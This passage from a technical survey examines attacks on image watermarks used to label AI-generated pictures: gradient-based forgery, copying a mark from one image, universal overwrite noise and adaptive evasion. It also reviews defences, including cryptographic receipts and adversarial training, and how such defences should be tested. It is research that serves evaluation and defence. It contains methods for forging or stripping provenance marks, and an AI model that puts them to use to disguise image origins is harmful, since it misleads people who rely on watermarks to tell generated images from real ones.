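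The technique of using several surrogates at once carries over from classifiers to decoders. Yanpei Liu, Dawn Song and colleagues reported in 2016 that perturbations optimised on several classifiers transfer better than those optimised on one, especially when the attacker wants a particular wrong class. But an ensemble of classifiers doesn't replace surrogate decoders. When Hu and colleagues applied a state-of-the-art classifier-ensemble attack to watermarks, its evasion rates stayed low.

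The gap between causing any wrong output and causing a chosen one is even larger when the output is a message. An attacker who only wants to evade detection can ignore how the target decoder labels its bits, because a random or partly reversed message evades detection under any labelling. Making the target read a specific message requires the right value in each position, and surrogates trained from independent random initializations contain no information about which position is which.

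## Writing a message by optimisation, and forging one

An attacker who has the real decoder avoids the labelling problem that defeats independently trained surrogates, because its gradients show which pixels control which bit. To make a decoder D read a chosen message m in an image x, the attacker can

minimise L(D(x + δ), m) + λ‖δ‖²

where L measures how far the logits are from the message and λ sets how heavily the objective penalises the change. A provider can run the same computation to embed its own watermark, and some schemes work this way and have no encoder at all.

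### Embedding without an encoder

Fernandez, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces*, embedded watermarks using a network that had not been trained for watermarking. Through self-supervised learning on unlabelled photographs, it had learned to give similar outputs for differently cropped, rotated and recoloured versions of the same picture. The network turns an image into a feature vector of 2,048 numbers, which a fixed linear transformation then whitens.

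The secret key is a random direction a, of length 1, in the space of feature vectors. An image with feature vector v counts as marked if

|v · a| > ‖v‖ · cos θ

so the vector has to lie within an angle θ of the line through a. To embed the mark, gradient descent changes the pixels until v has turned far enough towards this line. A PSNR limit keeps the change small, and most of it goes into textured areas, where it is hard to see. At each step, the optimiser randomly rotates, crops, resizes or blurs the image before computing the gradient, just as an attacker does to make a perturbation survive processing. To hide k bits, the scheme uses k random directions at right angles to each other and reads each bit from the sign of v's projection on one of them. The optimiser pushes every projection past a margin on the correct side of zero.

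Marks survived distortion much better with self-supervised features than with features from a similar network trained to classify objects. At 40 decibels and a false-positive rate of one in a million, the detector found 97% of marked images after a 25-degree rotation with self-supervised features and 54% with classifier features, although both networks had been trained on rotated images. After JPEG compression at quality 50, which neither network's training included, the detection rates were 81% and 20%, respectively.

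The method handled severe cropping poorly. In a test with 30-bit messages in images of 128 by 128 pixels, cropping to a tenth of the picture left 45% of the bits wrong, while the published figure for HiDDeN was close to zero. Compression left 16% wrong, compared with 23% for HiDDeN, which had trained on simulated compression.

### A decoder with random weights

In Adversarial Shallow Watermarking, Li and colleagues used an untrained decoder with only three layers and all its weights set by a random seed. The decoder averages small blocks of pixels, which dampens local disturbances. To write a message, an optimiser changes the image until this fixed decoder returns the message. Li and colleagues reasoned that a trained decoder copes with the distortions it was trained on but remains sensitive to others, while a shallow random one should react weakly to all of them.

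On 1,000 photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, the scheme embedded 36 bits at 38.6 decibels, and the decoder read every bit correctly before any distortion. After a Gaussian blur with a 7-pixel kernel, it still made almost no errors, while two trained schemes, MBRS and FIN, got about 10% and 30% of the bits wrong. Neither had been trained on blur, but both had been trained on JPEG compression, where they beat the random decoder. In a separate comparison, the random decoder got 28% of the bits wrong after a moderate change of hue, against 6% for a scheme trained with a second network that generates distortions.

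Adding layers to the random decoder made the marks fainter and easier to destroy. With six layers, the PSNR rose by 13 decibels to 51.6, and the error rate under JPEG compression at quality 50 rose from 4% to 40%. Li and colleagues attribute both effects to the greater sensitivity of deep networks. But the 13-decibel rise means that the marks were about 4.5 times weaker, which could by itself explain much of the increase in errors. A fair test of depth would compare marks of equal strength.

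A decoder that withstands distortion may still be easy to attack. Embedding a message already uses gradients through the random decoder to find a hard-to-see change to the image that makes the decoder return any chosen 36 bits. Anyone who has the seed can rebuild the decoder and do the same.

### Why a rare region is easy to reach

A false-positive rate describes only images that nobody has optimised, so a rate of one in a million doesn't show that forgery is difficult. Fernandez and colleagues ran their detector on the 1,281,167 photographs of ImageNet and found one false positive, about as many as their formula predicts. Yet 100 gradient steps were enough to move photographs into the region the detector counts as marked, at a PSNR of 40 decibels.

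The geometry of the feature space explains both results. After whitening, a typical feature vector has a length of about 45, spread over 2,048 directions, so its component along any one of them is usually around 1. For a false-positive rate of one in a million, the component along the key has to reach about 4.9, which almost never happens by chance. But an optimiser given the key's direction only has to add 4.9 units along it, which is about a tenth of the vector's length and turns the vector by about six degrees.

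Making the region less likely to be hit by chance hardly moves it further away. The probability that a normally distributed value exceeds z falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), so lowering the false-positive rate by a factor of a million, to one in 10¹², raises the required component only from 4.9 to 7.2.

Detectors that count matching bits behave in much the same way. Raising the threshold for 256 bits from 159 matches to 192 makes false positives over a hundred billion times rarer, but it only roughly doubles the number of matches a forger has to gain, from about 31 to 64.

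The forger has to know which message or direction to target. With white-box access to a decoder, one marked image is enough, because the forger can decode its message and use that as the target. A secret direction such as *a* is harder to obtain if the provider stores it separately from the network.

### A white-box test

*PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) tested white-box forgery against six published detectors and the score of its own scheme. The attacker had each detector's gradients and ran up to 150 steps of projected gradient descent on unmarked images, with a budget of 2/255. Ko and Kim set every threshold to a false-positive rate of 1%. The test included InvisMark, which marks finished images, and RingID and WIND, which mark the initial noise of a diffusion model.

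| Detector | Forgeries accepted | Average steps to acceptance | Average PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustMark | 100% | 2.4 | 75.7 |
| InvisMark | 100% | 3.1 | 72.7 |
| Stable Signature | 100% | 5.4 | 65.9 |
| HiDDeN | 100% | 8.1 | 63.0 |
| RingID | 100% | 2.3 | 74.5 |
| WIND | 100% | 22.2 | 55.8 |
| PP-Mark, score only | 76% | 17.4 | 67.7 |

The lenient thresholds made the attack easier. TrustMark's detector accepted images with a bit accuracy of 0.58, while unmarked images averaged about 0.48 and genuine marked ones about 1.00, so the forger had to raise bit accuracy by only about 0.10. A provider that screens millions of pictures would need a much lower false-positive rate, and therefore a stricter threshold. But the attack on TrustMark used fewer than 3 of its 150 steps on average, so it had many steps left to try to meet one.

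Some of these forgeries might be lost when the image is saved, because an ordinary image file stores only whole steps on the 0 to 255 scale. A PSNR of 75.7 decibels corresponds to a typical change of 0.04 steps, and even for WIND the typical change was below half a step. The attacker could continue the optimisation, since the budget allows a change of two full steps in every value.

PP-Mark's score did better than the others, but this result is also the least certain. The scheme shifts a diffusion model's initial noise up or down at 1,000 positions, in a pattern derived from a secret key, and the score measures how well the recovered noise fits that pattern. When Ko and Kim repeated the attack on 100 images from SDXL, a larger generator, PP-Mark accepted only 11% of the forgeries, while TrustMark and InvisMark still accepted all of them.

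The average PSNR in the SDXL attack on PP-Mark was 85.6 decibels. If each changed value had moved by the full two steps, only about 140 of the 3.1 million values in an image would have changed. Ko and Kim attribute this to a spatially sparse gradient, which left most pixels unchanged. An attack that barely alters the image may have failed because its gradients were poor, so the 11% is weak evidence that the score itself is hard to forge.

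### Copying a mark from one image

A forger can also copy a watermark from one picture to another without using the decoder. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025) do this with a single marked image, without needing to know its message.

They first train a network R to give a natural photograph x⁺ a higher score than a copy x⁻ to which they have added artificial waves, lines or noise. The training loss for each pair is

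−log σ(R(x⁺) − R(x⁻))

where σ is the sigmoid function. No real watermarks appear in the training data. Given a marked image x, gradient ascent then looks for the pattern δ that maximises R(x − δ), in other words the pattern whose removal makes the picture look most natural. This δ is an estimate of the watermark, and the forger adds it to any other picture.

The method works only if R's gradients point towards a cleaner image. At first they didn't, and following them added new patterns such as checkerboards. Souček and colleagues solved this by also training R on corrupted images that they had perturbed to raise the score R gave them. For VideoSeal, this raised the bit accuracy of the forgeries from 0.49, about chance, to 0.83.

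The main test used watermarks lifted from 100 images and added to 100 others. The average bit accuracy was 1.00 for CIN, which uses 32-bit messages, 0.83 for MBRS and VideoSeal, and 0.61 for TrustMark. With MBRS's 256 bits, 0.83 means about 212 matches, far more than the 159 needed for a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. At the same message length, 0.61 would fall just short of that threshold. These are averages, so they don't give the share of forgeries that a detector would accept.

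The differences depend on whether the encoder and the decoder take the picture into account. CIN and MBRS add nearly the same pattern to every image, so averaging 100 marked images reveals it. VideoSeal's encoder adapts the pattern to the picture, which defeats averaging, but its decoder depends little on the picture and still reads a pattern copied from another image. Souček and colleagues suspect that both parts of TrustMark depend strongly on the picture. They recommend training decoders to reject watermarks from other images. This could stop copying, but a white-box forger could still optimise a new pattern for each picture.

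The forged images had an average PSNR of 31.3 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 7 steps. The method can blur fine natural textures such as water. Subtracting the estimated pattern can also remove a watermark, and Gesny and Giboulot include the method among the removal attacks they compare.

### One noise image for many messages

Li, Liao and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Overwrite Attack Against DNN-based Image Watermarking Models*, looked for a single noise image δ that changes the message in as many marked pictures as possible. With m(x) as the message in picture x, they

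maximise the average of L(D(x + δ), m(x)) over marked pictures x, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ξ

where ξ is the perturbation budget. The optimisation takes less than half an hour and happens only once. Adding the finished noise to 1,000 pictures then takes less than 20 milliseconds.

A linear decoder shows how one pattern can work against every message. Adding the pattern δ shifts each logit by an amount that doesn't depend on the picture. A large enough shift can push all the logits towards one fixed message, which agrees with a randomly chosen message in about half its bits. The pattern then acts like a stronger watermark that overrides the original. It can't reverse every bit of every message, because a bit that is 1 in one picture may be 0 in another.

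The researchers tested HiDDeN on photographs from the COCO collection, and Stable Signature and Tree-Ring on images generated from COCO captions. With white-box access, the attack reduced the share of marked images traced to the right message by 79 percentage points for HiDDeN and 97 for Stable Signature, but by only 29 for Tree-Ring.

The attack also works without the decoder if the attacker can, as a customer, get images with known messages from the encoder. A surrogate decoder trained on 10,000 such images learns how the real decoder labels the bits, which a surrogate with its own encoder can't do. Noise optimised on this surrogate caused drops of 65, 92 and 12 percentage points for the same three schemes.

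A set of 150 noise images, from which a small network picks one for each picture, worked even better. When Li and colleagues retrained the decoders on pictures with the noise added, the attack became weaker but still outperformed Gaussian noise, blur and compression.

The noise is trained only to change the message, so the attacked picture will usually match no customer rather than the wrong one. To forge an attribution, the attacker would have to train the noise to produce a particular customer's message. This should be possible by the linear argument, perhaps with stronger noise, but the experiments don't test it.

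### Tying acceptance to a proof

White-box forgery relies on the detector accepting any image whose pixels produce a high enough score. In its stricter mode, PP-Mark accepts an image only if the score passes the threshold and the image comes with a valid cryptographic receipt. Optimising the pixels can still raise the score, but it can't create a receipt.

The receipt relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short string in such a way that nobody can feasibly work backwards or find two inputs with the same result. When the producer generates an image, it hashes the prompt, the random seed, the model's name and the image size together with its secret key. The result is a public binding value, which determines the pattern in the initial noise. The producer then issues a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the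 data. It establishes four facts:

- The producer knows the secret key behind the binding value.
- The producer has committed to one list of 1,000 noise values and can't change it later.
- A hash of the image's pixels, the generation details and this commitment determines which 32 values the proof checks.
- Those 32 values are the ones that the binding value prescribes.

If an attacker changes even one pixel, the hash changes and the receipt no longer matches the image. The stricter mode therefore accepted none of the white-box forgeries on either generator. This result follows from the design, so it doesn't show that the score is any harder to forge.

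Without the proof, an attacker could leave the pixels alone and change the pattern that the detector looks for. Ko and Kim simulated this by trying 10,000 random binding values on each of 100 images. They assumed the attacker had stolen the signing key and could sign the accompanying data. A detector that checked only the score and the signature accepted a fabricated value for every image. Each value had about a 0.7% chance of passing, so around 70 of the 10,000 should pass by luck. PP-Mark blocks this attack because a valid binding value requires the producer's secret key, which is separate from the signing key.

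The guarantee holds against outsiders as long as the key stays secret, the hash function and the proof system are sound, and the verifier knows which binding value the producer has claimed. It is weaker against the producer. If 125 of the 1,000 committed values are wrong, the check of 32 values has a 1.3% chance of missing them all, and if only a handful are wrong, it usually misses them. The proof also doesn't re-run the generator, so a dishonest producer could apparently optimise a real photograph until its score passed, then issue a valid receipt for it. Ko and Kim tested a simpler fraud, in which the producer leaves the image unmarked, and the score detected it in all 100 cases.

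Legitimate compression invalidates the receipt too, because it changes the pixels. If the image is saved in another format, the receipt stays valid only if every pixel keeps its value. After JPEG compression at quality 25, the score still detected the watermark in 94 of 100 images, but the stricter mode would reject them all. If a website compresses every upload, its users can rely only on the score, which accepted 76% of white-box forgeries in the main test. The producer can issue a new receipt for the compressed copy, using an estimated 17 seconds of computation and 2.8 megabytes of data.

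A perceptual hash, which gives similar-looking images the same value, might let the receipt survive compression, but Ko and Kim rejected it because different images could then share a receipt. They recommend the stricter mode when the original file survives, as with legal evidence. They acknowledge that an ordinary digital signature on the pixel hash is simpler for checking only whether someone has altered the image. Unlike a signature alone, the proof also provides evidence that the image carries the watermark. Neither helps against evasion, because anyone can delete the receipt or change a pixel. A missing receipt is therefore no evidence that a picture is a real photograph.

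## Training on worst-case perturbations and testing the result

A receipt helps against forgery, but it can't restore an erased watermark. To resist evasion, a provider has to make the encoder and decoder harder to defeat. The most direct method is to attack them throughout training so that they learn to preserve the message despite the attacks.

Some watermarking papers also use the term "adversarial training" for training on blur and compression. Such training uses a fixed list of distortions that would be the same for any network. An optimised perturbation depends on the network's current weights, so the trainer has to compute a new one for each image at every step. Other papers use the term for a mixture of both. For each marked training image, Jiang and colleagues choose at random between no processing, four ordinary distortions and their own random-message attack. *Decoupling Defense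 Strategies for Robust Image Watermarking* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses "joint adversarial training" for training both networks through a noise layer that simulates attacks, whether compression or optimised perturbations.

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues state the training problem for classifiers as

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

where θ stands for the network's weights, x for a training image, y for its correct label and ε for the perturbation budget. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and projected gradient descent solves it approximately. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the network sees the attacked images. In each step, the trainer attacks a batch of images with the current weights, treats the resulting perturbations as constants and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The adjustment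 makes those perturbations obsolete, so the next batch needs a new attack.

Training against an attack with k gradient steps takes about k + 1 times the usual computation. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps for small photographs, so their training took roughly eight times as much. An attacker targeting one image can run thousands of steps. This difference in steps matters because the network only learns to resist the perturbations that the training attack finds. Networks trained on single-step attacks sometimes learn to make that single step ineffective but remain easy to fool with several.

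The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The min-max network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87% of unaltered images correctly and 46% of attacked ones. The corresponding figures for an ordinarily trained network were 95% and less than 4%.

RobustBench ranks classifiers on this test, using a fixed set of attacks, some of which use gradients. In April 2026, the networks ranked 32nd to 36th, which used methods from 2019 to 2022, correctly classified about 60% of attacked images and between 87% and 90% of unaltered ones. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported 74% accuracy on attacked images in 2024. They estimated that this accuracy would level off near 90%, based on how it grew with larger networks and more data.

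### What changes for a watermark

A watermark has two networks to train, so the objective becomes

minimise over E and D the average of [ max L(D(E(x, m) + δ), m) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

where E is the encoder, D the decoder and m the message. A classifier has to accept photographs as they come. A watermark encoder produces the very image that the attacker starts from, so it can place that image far from the boundaries where decoded bits flip. This gives the provider an advantage that the designer of a classifier lacks.

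The advantage has a limit, because subtracting the watermark is itself a perturbation. If the encoder changes no pixel value by more than ε, the unmarked original lies within an ℓ∞ budget of ε around the marked image, so at least one perturbation within that budget removes the mark completely, however the networks were trained. The same reasoning applies to PSNR. If the marked image and the original differ by 37 decibels, an attacker who may degrade the image to 37 decibels is allowed a large enough change to restore the original. The attacker doesn't have the original, so a gradient search may miss this perturbation, but it exists whenever the attack's budget is larger than the watermark, even if the decoder withstands the attack.

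Jiang and colleagues tested their mixed training on HiDDeN. The evasion rate stayed the same, because the attack keeps increasing the perturbation until it succeeds. The attack needed a larger perturbation, but one still small enough to preserve the image's visual quality and much smaller than the changes ordinary processing had to make. An attacker with query access needed more queries to get an equally small perturbation, though a moderate number was still enough.

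Along with this modest gain, the training reduced bit accuracy on unattacked marked images to about 0.87. If errors were independent, a detector that needs 25 of 30 bits to match would miss almost a fifth of those images.

### AdvMark: training the encoder first

Chen and colleagues attribute this loss of accuracy to training the decoder. When an attacked image decodes to the wrong message, training shifts the decoder's decision boundary to put that image on the correct side, and the decoder can then misread unattacked images. Jointly trained versions of HiDDeN, MBRS, Stable Signature, PIMoG and StegaStamp decoded only 88% to 93% of the bits correctly from marked but unattacked COCO photographs.

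The boundary may not explain all of the lost accuracy. The jointly trained MBRS decoded 93% of the bits from unaltered images but 100% after noise or blur. A decoder that works perfectly on noisy images should also work on clean ones, so including more unaltered images in the training mix might have recovered some of the accuracy.

AdvMark, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, fine-tunes an existing scheme, in most experiments MBRS. Its first stage mainly trains the encoder. For each marked image, a white-box attack looks for a perturbation δ that solves

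minimise |0.5 − MSE(clamp(D(x + δ)), m)| subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 20/255

The clamp limits the decoder's outputs to between 0 and 1, and MSE is the mean squared error between them and the message. If every output is exactly 0 or 1, this error equals the share of wrong bits, so the goal of the attack is to get half the bits wrong. The defender knows the true message and can optimize for this goal directly, while a real attacker has to use a random message. The encoder then learns to produce a marked image that resembles the original and decodes correctly both with and without the attack. After ten encoder updates, the decoder is updated once, but only if bit accuracy under attack is still below 0.95.

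The second stage optimises each marked image directly, without further training, much as the schemes without an encoder do. The aim is for the decoder to still read the message after JPEG compression, noise, blur, a brightness change or regeneration. Regeneration uses a diffusion model to add noise to the image's compressed representation and then remove it, which also removes much of the watermark. The optimiser skips any attack that the image already survives with a bit accuracy of 0.95, and stops before the PSNR falls below 36 decibels. It also keeps the image close to the first stage's output to preserve the resistance to optimised perturbations.

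The two stages are separate because defending against the three kinds of attack (ordinary distortion, regeneration and optimised perturbation) involves conflicting requirements. Chen and colleagues argue that training against all of them at once converges slowly, since regeneration takes many diffusion steps and a white-box attack needs the decoder's gradients. Their measurements support the claim that the requirements conflict. The table gives bit accuracy on COCO photographs with 30-bit messages.

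| Version | PSNR (dB) | JPEG | Four distortions combined | Regeneration | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBRS, trained jointly | 32.1 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| First stage only | 36.7 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Second stage only | 34.7 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Both stages | 37.0 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Training the encoder against optimised perturbations made the mark easier to destroy by compression and regeneration. Optimising the image against compression and regeneration did not protect the mark against a white-box attack. Even with the second stage in place, doubling the number of encoder updates raised accuracy under the white-box attack to 1.00 but lowered accuracy under JPEG compression to 0.90.

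A stronger watermark can't account for AdvMark's accuracy under the white-box attack. When Chen and colleagues varied the strength of the jointly trained MBRS, its accuracy was 0.72 at 38.0 decibels and 0.89 at 28.1 decibels, compared with AdvMark's 0.98 at 37.0 decibels. Starting from HiDDeN, AdvMark raised accuracy from 0.57 to 0.91 at almost the same image quality.

They explain the division of labour partly on mathematical grounds. Optimising an image against a white-box attack would require differentiating through the attack, which itself uses gradients. This involves second derivatives, which take a lot of computation and are mostly close to zero in networks made of linear pieces. The argument isn't entirely convincing, because min-max training avoids second derivatives by treating the perturbation as a constant, and the second stage could presumably do the same.

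Chen and colleagues also give a theorem about the second stage. If no perturbation up to size α changes the message in the first image, and the second image lies within a distance d of the first, then no perturbation up to size α − d changes the message in the second. This follows from the triangle inequality. They report α = 0.012 and d = 0.007, and measured a bound of 0.010 for the final image, better than the 0.005 the theorem gives. The theorem assumes that the first image is robust, which is supported only by experiments, so the result isn't a certificate of robustness.

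### MOLM: accuracy at ten decibels

*MOLM* (Fares, Tastan and colleagues, 2025) reports an even stronger result without training on optimised perturbations. The scheme builds the message into an image generator through low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to a network whose own weights stay fixed. The network that expands the compressed representation into pixels has four adapters in each of 14 blocks. Two message bits select the active adapter in each block, so the message has 28 bits. A separate decoder learns to read the message from the finished image.

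The white-box attacker has access to the decoder and attacks it using projected gradient descent, with a limit on the mean squared error. Fares and colleagues compare a decoder trained without distortions with one trained on ordinary image distortions.

| Largest mean squared error allowed | Corresponding PSNR (dB) | Bit accuracy, trained without distortions | Bit accuracy, trained with distortions |
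|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 30 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

At 10 decibels, a typical pixel value may change by almost a third of the full range, which would ruin any picture. An accuracy of 0.96 would therefore mean that no usable image escapes detection.

Attribution is less secure than this figure suggests. Fares and colleagues match an image to one of 1,000 users only if at most one of 28 bits is wrong. If each bit had an independent 4% chance of error, about 31% of images would have two or more wrong bits and match no user.

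The result is surprising because training on ordinary distortions doesn't usually help much against optimised ones. In Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiment, training on random noise left the error rate under attack almost unchanged. Either MOLM is an exception or the attack on it was weak.

### Gradients that mislead the attacker

A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the attack would have succeeded against a vulnerable network. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine classifier defences, all recently accepted at a major conference. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the gradient was missing, random or close to zero. An attacker who followed such a gradient would miss small perturbations that still fooled the network. By approximating and averaging gradients, they defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.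 They found no obfuscated gradients in the min-max training of Mądry and colleagues.

They also listed signs that a defence has misled the attack instead of making the network robust:

- A single gradient step works better than many.
- Attacks without access to the network work better than white-box attacks.
- Random sampling finds a successful perturbation where the gradient search finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
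- The attack still fails when the budget is unlimited.

An attack that fails even with no limit on the size of the perturbation must be broken, because the attacker could simply replace the picture with any other.

A reliable test of a defence uses an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of that defence. The attacker can use gradient approximation and averaging, but may also have to choose a new loss function.

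By 2020, most defenders claimed to test against adaptive attacks. That year, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published classifier defences whose designers had tried to test them this way. They had picked the defences as instructive cases, so the result doesn't show how often defences fail in general. The same year, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein tested more than 50 published networks with AutoAttack, the fixed set of attacks that RobustBench now uses. They found lower robustness than originally reported for all but one.

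A fixed set of attacks makes results comparable and catches careless evaluations, but it can't anticipate every defence.

### An adaptive objective for watermarks

Lukas, Diaa and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks*, turned the adaptive attack on a watermark into an optimisation problem. Their attacker knows the watermarking method but not the provider's secret key or message, and has no access to the detector. The attacker looks for an image transformation A that will

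maximise the average over keys k of [ p(A(x), k) + Q(A(x), x) ]

where x is an image marked with key k. The p-value p is the probability that an unmarked image would match the message at least as well by chance, so a high value means that the detector finds no mark. Q measures how similar the attacked image looks to the marked one.

The attacker can't compute this average for the provider's generator, but can produce keys with the published method and an openly available generator. Lukas and colleagues call these surrogate keys. If the method's detector has no useful gradient, the attacker marks many images with a surrogate key, trains a neural network to read the messages from them, and uses that network's gradients instead.

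Two attacks use the surrogate keys. One adds an optimised perturbation to each image. The other fine-tunes an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, so that its reconstructions look the same but lose the watermark. After this one-time fine-tuning, the autoencoder works on new images without further optimisation.

In the experiments, the provider used Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the attacker used the weaker version 1.1. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attacks left between 0.8% and 6.3% of images detectable across the five watermarking schemes tested. Perturbations of at most 2/255 were enough against Tree-Ring, and the autoencoder worked best on the other four. Blur, JPEG compression, cropping, noise and rotation did not remove the watermarks, so a test limited to those would have rated all five schemes as robust. The optimisation took less than an hour on one graphics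 card.

Knowing the method and optimising the attack both mattered. Without fine-tuning, the autoencoder removed only one of the five watermarks. A single surrogate key was enough in every case. Lukas and colleagues regard this as a design flaw because it means the choice of key has little effect on how a scheme marks images. However, the optimised perturbations failed against two schemes, RivaGAN and WDM, even with a budget of 10/255. The researchers suspect that keys for these schemes vary more, so a perturbation made for one key doesn't transfer to another.

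Two of the defeated schemes use hand-designed wavelet transforms. When Chen and colleagues compared AdvMark with such a scheme, they left out the white-box attack because the scheme's transformations aren't differentiable. By the standard of Lukas and colleagues, the scheme should still be tested, because a missing gradient hinders only one way of attacking it.

### Testing the claim for MOLM

The MOLM experiment shows several signs of a weak attack. Its budget of 10 decibels is close to unlimited. An attack with that budget could replace any picture with a uniform patch of its average colour, provided the standard deviation of the pixel values around that colour is below 0.32, as it is for most photographs. The patch would contain no message, so the bits decoded from it would match about half the bits of a random message. Yet the attack left 96% of the bits correct.

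Perturbations that defeat the decoder also exist at 20 decibels, which is a mean squared error of 0.01. With the same prompt and starting noise, MOLM's marked and unmarked pictures from Stable Diffusion have an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 23.5 decibels, or a mean squared error of about 0.0045. For a typical image, the unmarked version is therefore well within the 0.01 budget, even though the attack left 99% of the bits right at that budget.

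Fares and colleagues also report attacks that do more damage without using the decoder. The strongest setting of a neural compression method reduced bit accuracy to 0.61, and regeneration reduced it to between 0.82 and 0.85. A compressed copy is normally much closer to the original than an image at 10 decibels is, so the white-box attacker could have done better by compressing the image instead of using gradients.

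The attack's perturbations were probably much smaller than the limit allowed. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares a set of images with real photographs and is lower for more realistic sets, rose only from 28.4 to 29.0 when the allowed squared error rose a hundredfold. Images degraded to the allowed limit of 10 decibels should look far less realistic than a distance of 29.0 indicates.

The loss function offers a likely explanation. The attack minimises the average of

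(σ(z) − ½)²

over the bits, where z is a logit and σ the sigmoid function. This makes the decoder unsure of each bit, but it doesn't make the bits wrong. If the attack reduces the logit of every 1 to 0.04 and raises that of every 0 to −0.04, all the sigmoid values lie within 0.01 of one half and the loss is almost zero, but the decoder still reads the whole message correctly.

The sigmoid also shrinks the gradient from the most confident bits. A logit of 10 contributes about 2,000 times less than a logit of 1, so the search concentrates on bits that are already uncertain. Training on distortions may have made the decoder more confident, which would explain why it seemed to help so much. The larger logits would then have weakened this attack without making the image harder to perturb.

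Fares and colleagues call the attack adaptive because the attacker has the decoder's weights and the detection threshold. But the attacker doesn't use them to find a better loss or starting point. A better test would attack the logits, target a random message, and raise the perturbation budget until the attack succeeds. This would measure how large a perturbation MOLM withstands.

They also tried an attacker who knows the whole method and retrains it on other data with a different random seed. The original decoder read the messages in this attacker's images no better than chance, as expected of two independently trained codes. This is evidence against one kind of forgery. Lukas and colleagues would instead optimise an attack on the retrained decoder and check whether the result also evades the original. The experiments include neither this attack nor a white-box forgery. In the only other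 forgery test, the attacker estimated the mark by averaging up to 5,000 images, and the forgery failed, with bit accuracy staying near one half.

### Testing the claim for AdvMark

The evidence for AdvMark is stronger. Its white-box test uses the random-message attack, which is designed to cause actual decoding errors. The same attack reduced accuracy to about one half for three other schemes in the comparison and for AdvMark without its first stage, so the attack can't be badly broken.

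However, the attack's budget again allows larger changes than the watermark typically makes. The training attack may change every value by up to 20 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, whereas AdvMark's PSNR of 37 decibels corresponds to a typical change of 3.6 steps. At this PSNR, the watermark can change at most about 3% of an image's values by more than 20 steps. A perturbation within the attack's budget could therefore restore at least about 97% of the values exactly and bring the rest closer to the original, which would almost certainly remove the message.

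If the test used the same budget as the training, the 0.98 means that the search missed this perturbation. Chen and colleagues describe the first stage as moving images into a "non-attackable" region, which can't be literally true at 20 steps. Making the search harder is still useful, since a real attacker also has to search, but we can't tell how much harder it becomes until somebody tries a better search.

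Chen and colleagues report the white-box result as the share of correct bits within a fixed limit. Jiang and colleagues instead increase the limit until the attack succeeds and report the size of the perturbation. Their measure would show how large a perturbation this attack needs to defeat AdvMark, and whether it can succeed at all. If bit accuracy stayed high even under a very large limit, the gradients would have to be misleading.

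An adaptive attacker would also start the search somewhere other than the marked image, because the encoder has learned to produce images from which a gradient search makes little progress. The attacker could first estimate the unmarked image, for instance with the image-preference method of Souček and colleagues, and search from there. Trying several random starting points would be a simpler check.

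The loss in the training attack clamps outputs to the range from 0 to 1, so a bit with an output of 1.2 contributes no gradient. The encoder may therefore have trained against a weaker attack than one would expect from 20 steps. The published test doesn't have this problem, because its loss has no clamp.

Attackers without the decoder's weights got mixed results:

- A surrogate attack left every bit correct. It didn't use the large sets of surrogate decoders with which Hu and colleagues evaded HiDDeN and StegaStamp.
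- The query attack always succeeds by design, but it had to reduce image quality considerably. It started from random noise, while the version that Jiang and colleagues adapted to watermarks starts from a compressed copy.
- Regeneration reduced bit accuracy to 0.87, and to 0.81 when an optimised perturbation came before it.

Regeneration is probably the most practical of these threats. The second stage prepares images for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the test model that is meant to be unfamiliar is version 1.5, a close relative. Neither was optimised to remove AdvMark's watermark. In experiments by Lukas and colleagues, an autoencoder removed one of five watermarking schemes before fine-tuning and all five afterwards, so 0.87 is best read as the result against an attacker who has not fine-tuned a model to remove the watermark.

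Chen and colleagues didn't test AdvMark against forgery, and its design gives no reason to expect protection. A forger starts with an unmarked photograph and never uses the encoder, so training the encoder can't prevent the forgery. AdvMark's second stage uses the decoder's gradients to make a message survive compression and regeneration, and a forger with the decoder could use them in the same way to write a message.

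### Automated audits

Each of these audits needs a specialist who can read a defence, work out why an attack fails and write a better attack. In March 2025, Nicholas Carlini, Javier Rando and colleagues published AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that measures whether language models can do this work on their own. The models receive the code of a classifier defence and must produce images that defeat it.

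One agent broke 75% of the defences that the researchers had written as clean exercises, but only 13% of those in their original research code. A stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. The gap between exercises and real defences suggests that untidy research code was a large part of the difficulty. These results predate current models, which are much better at writing and repairing code, so they are a poor guide to what an automated audit could achieve in late 2026.

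## Guarantees from added noise

A certificate proves that no perturbation below a stated size changes the detector's decision, whatever the attacker knows and however long they search. Failed attacks can't prove this, because a better attack might succeed. For large networks, researchers mostly get certificates from randomised smoothing, which runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority answer.

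### The majority answer and its radius

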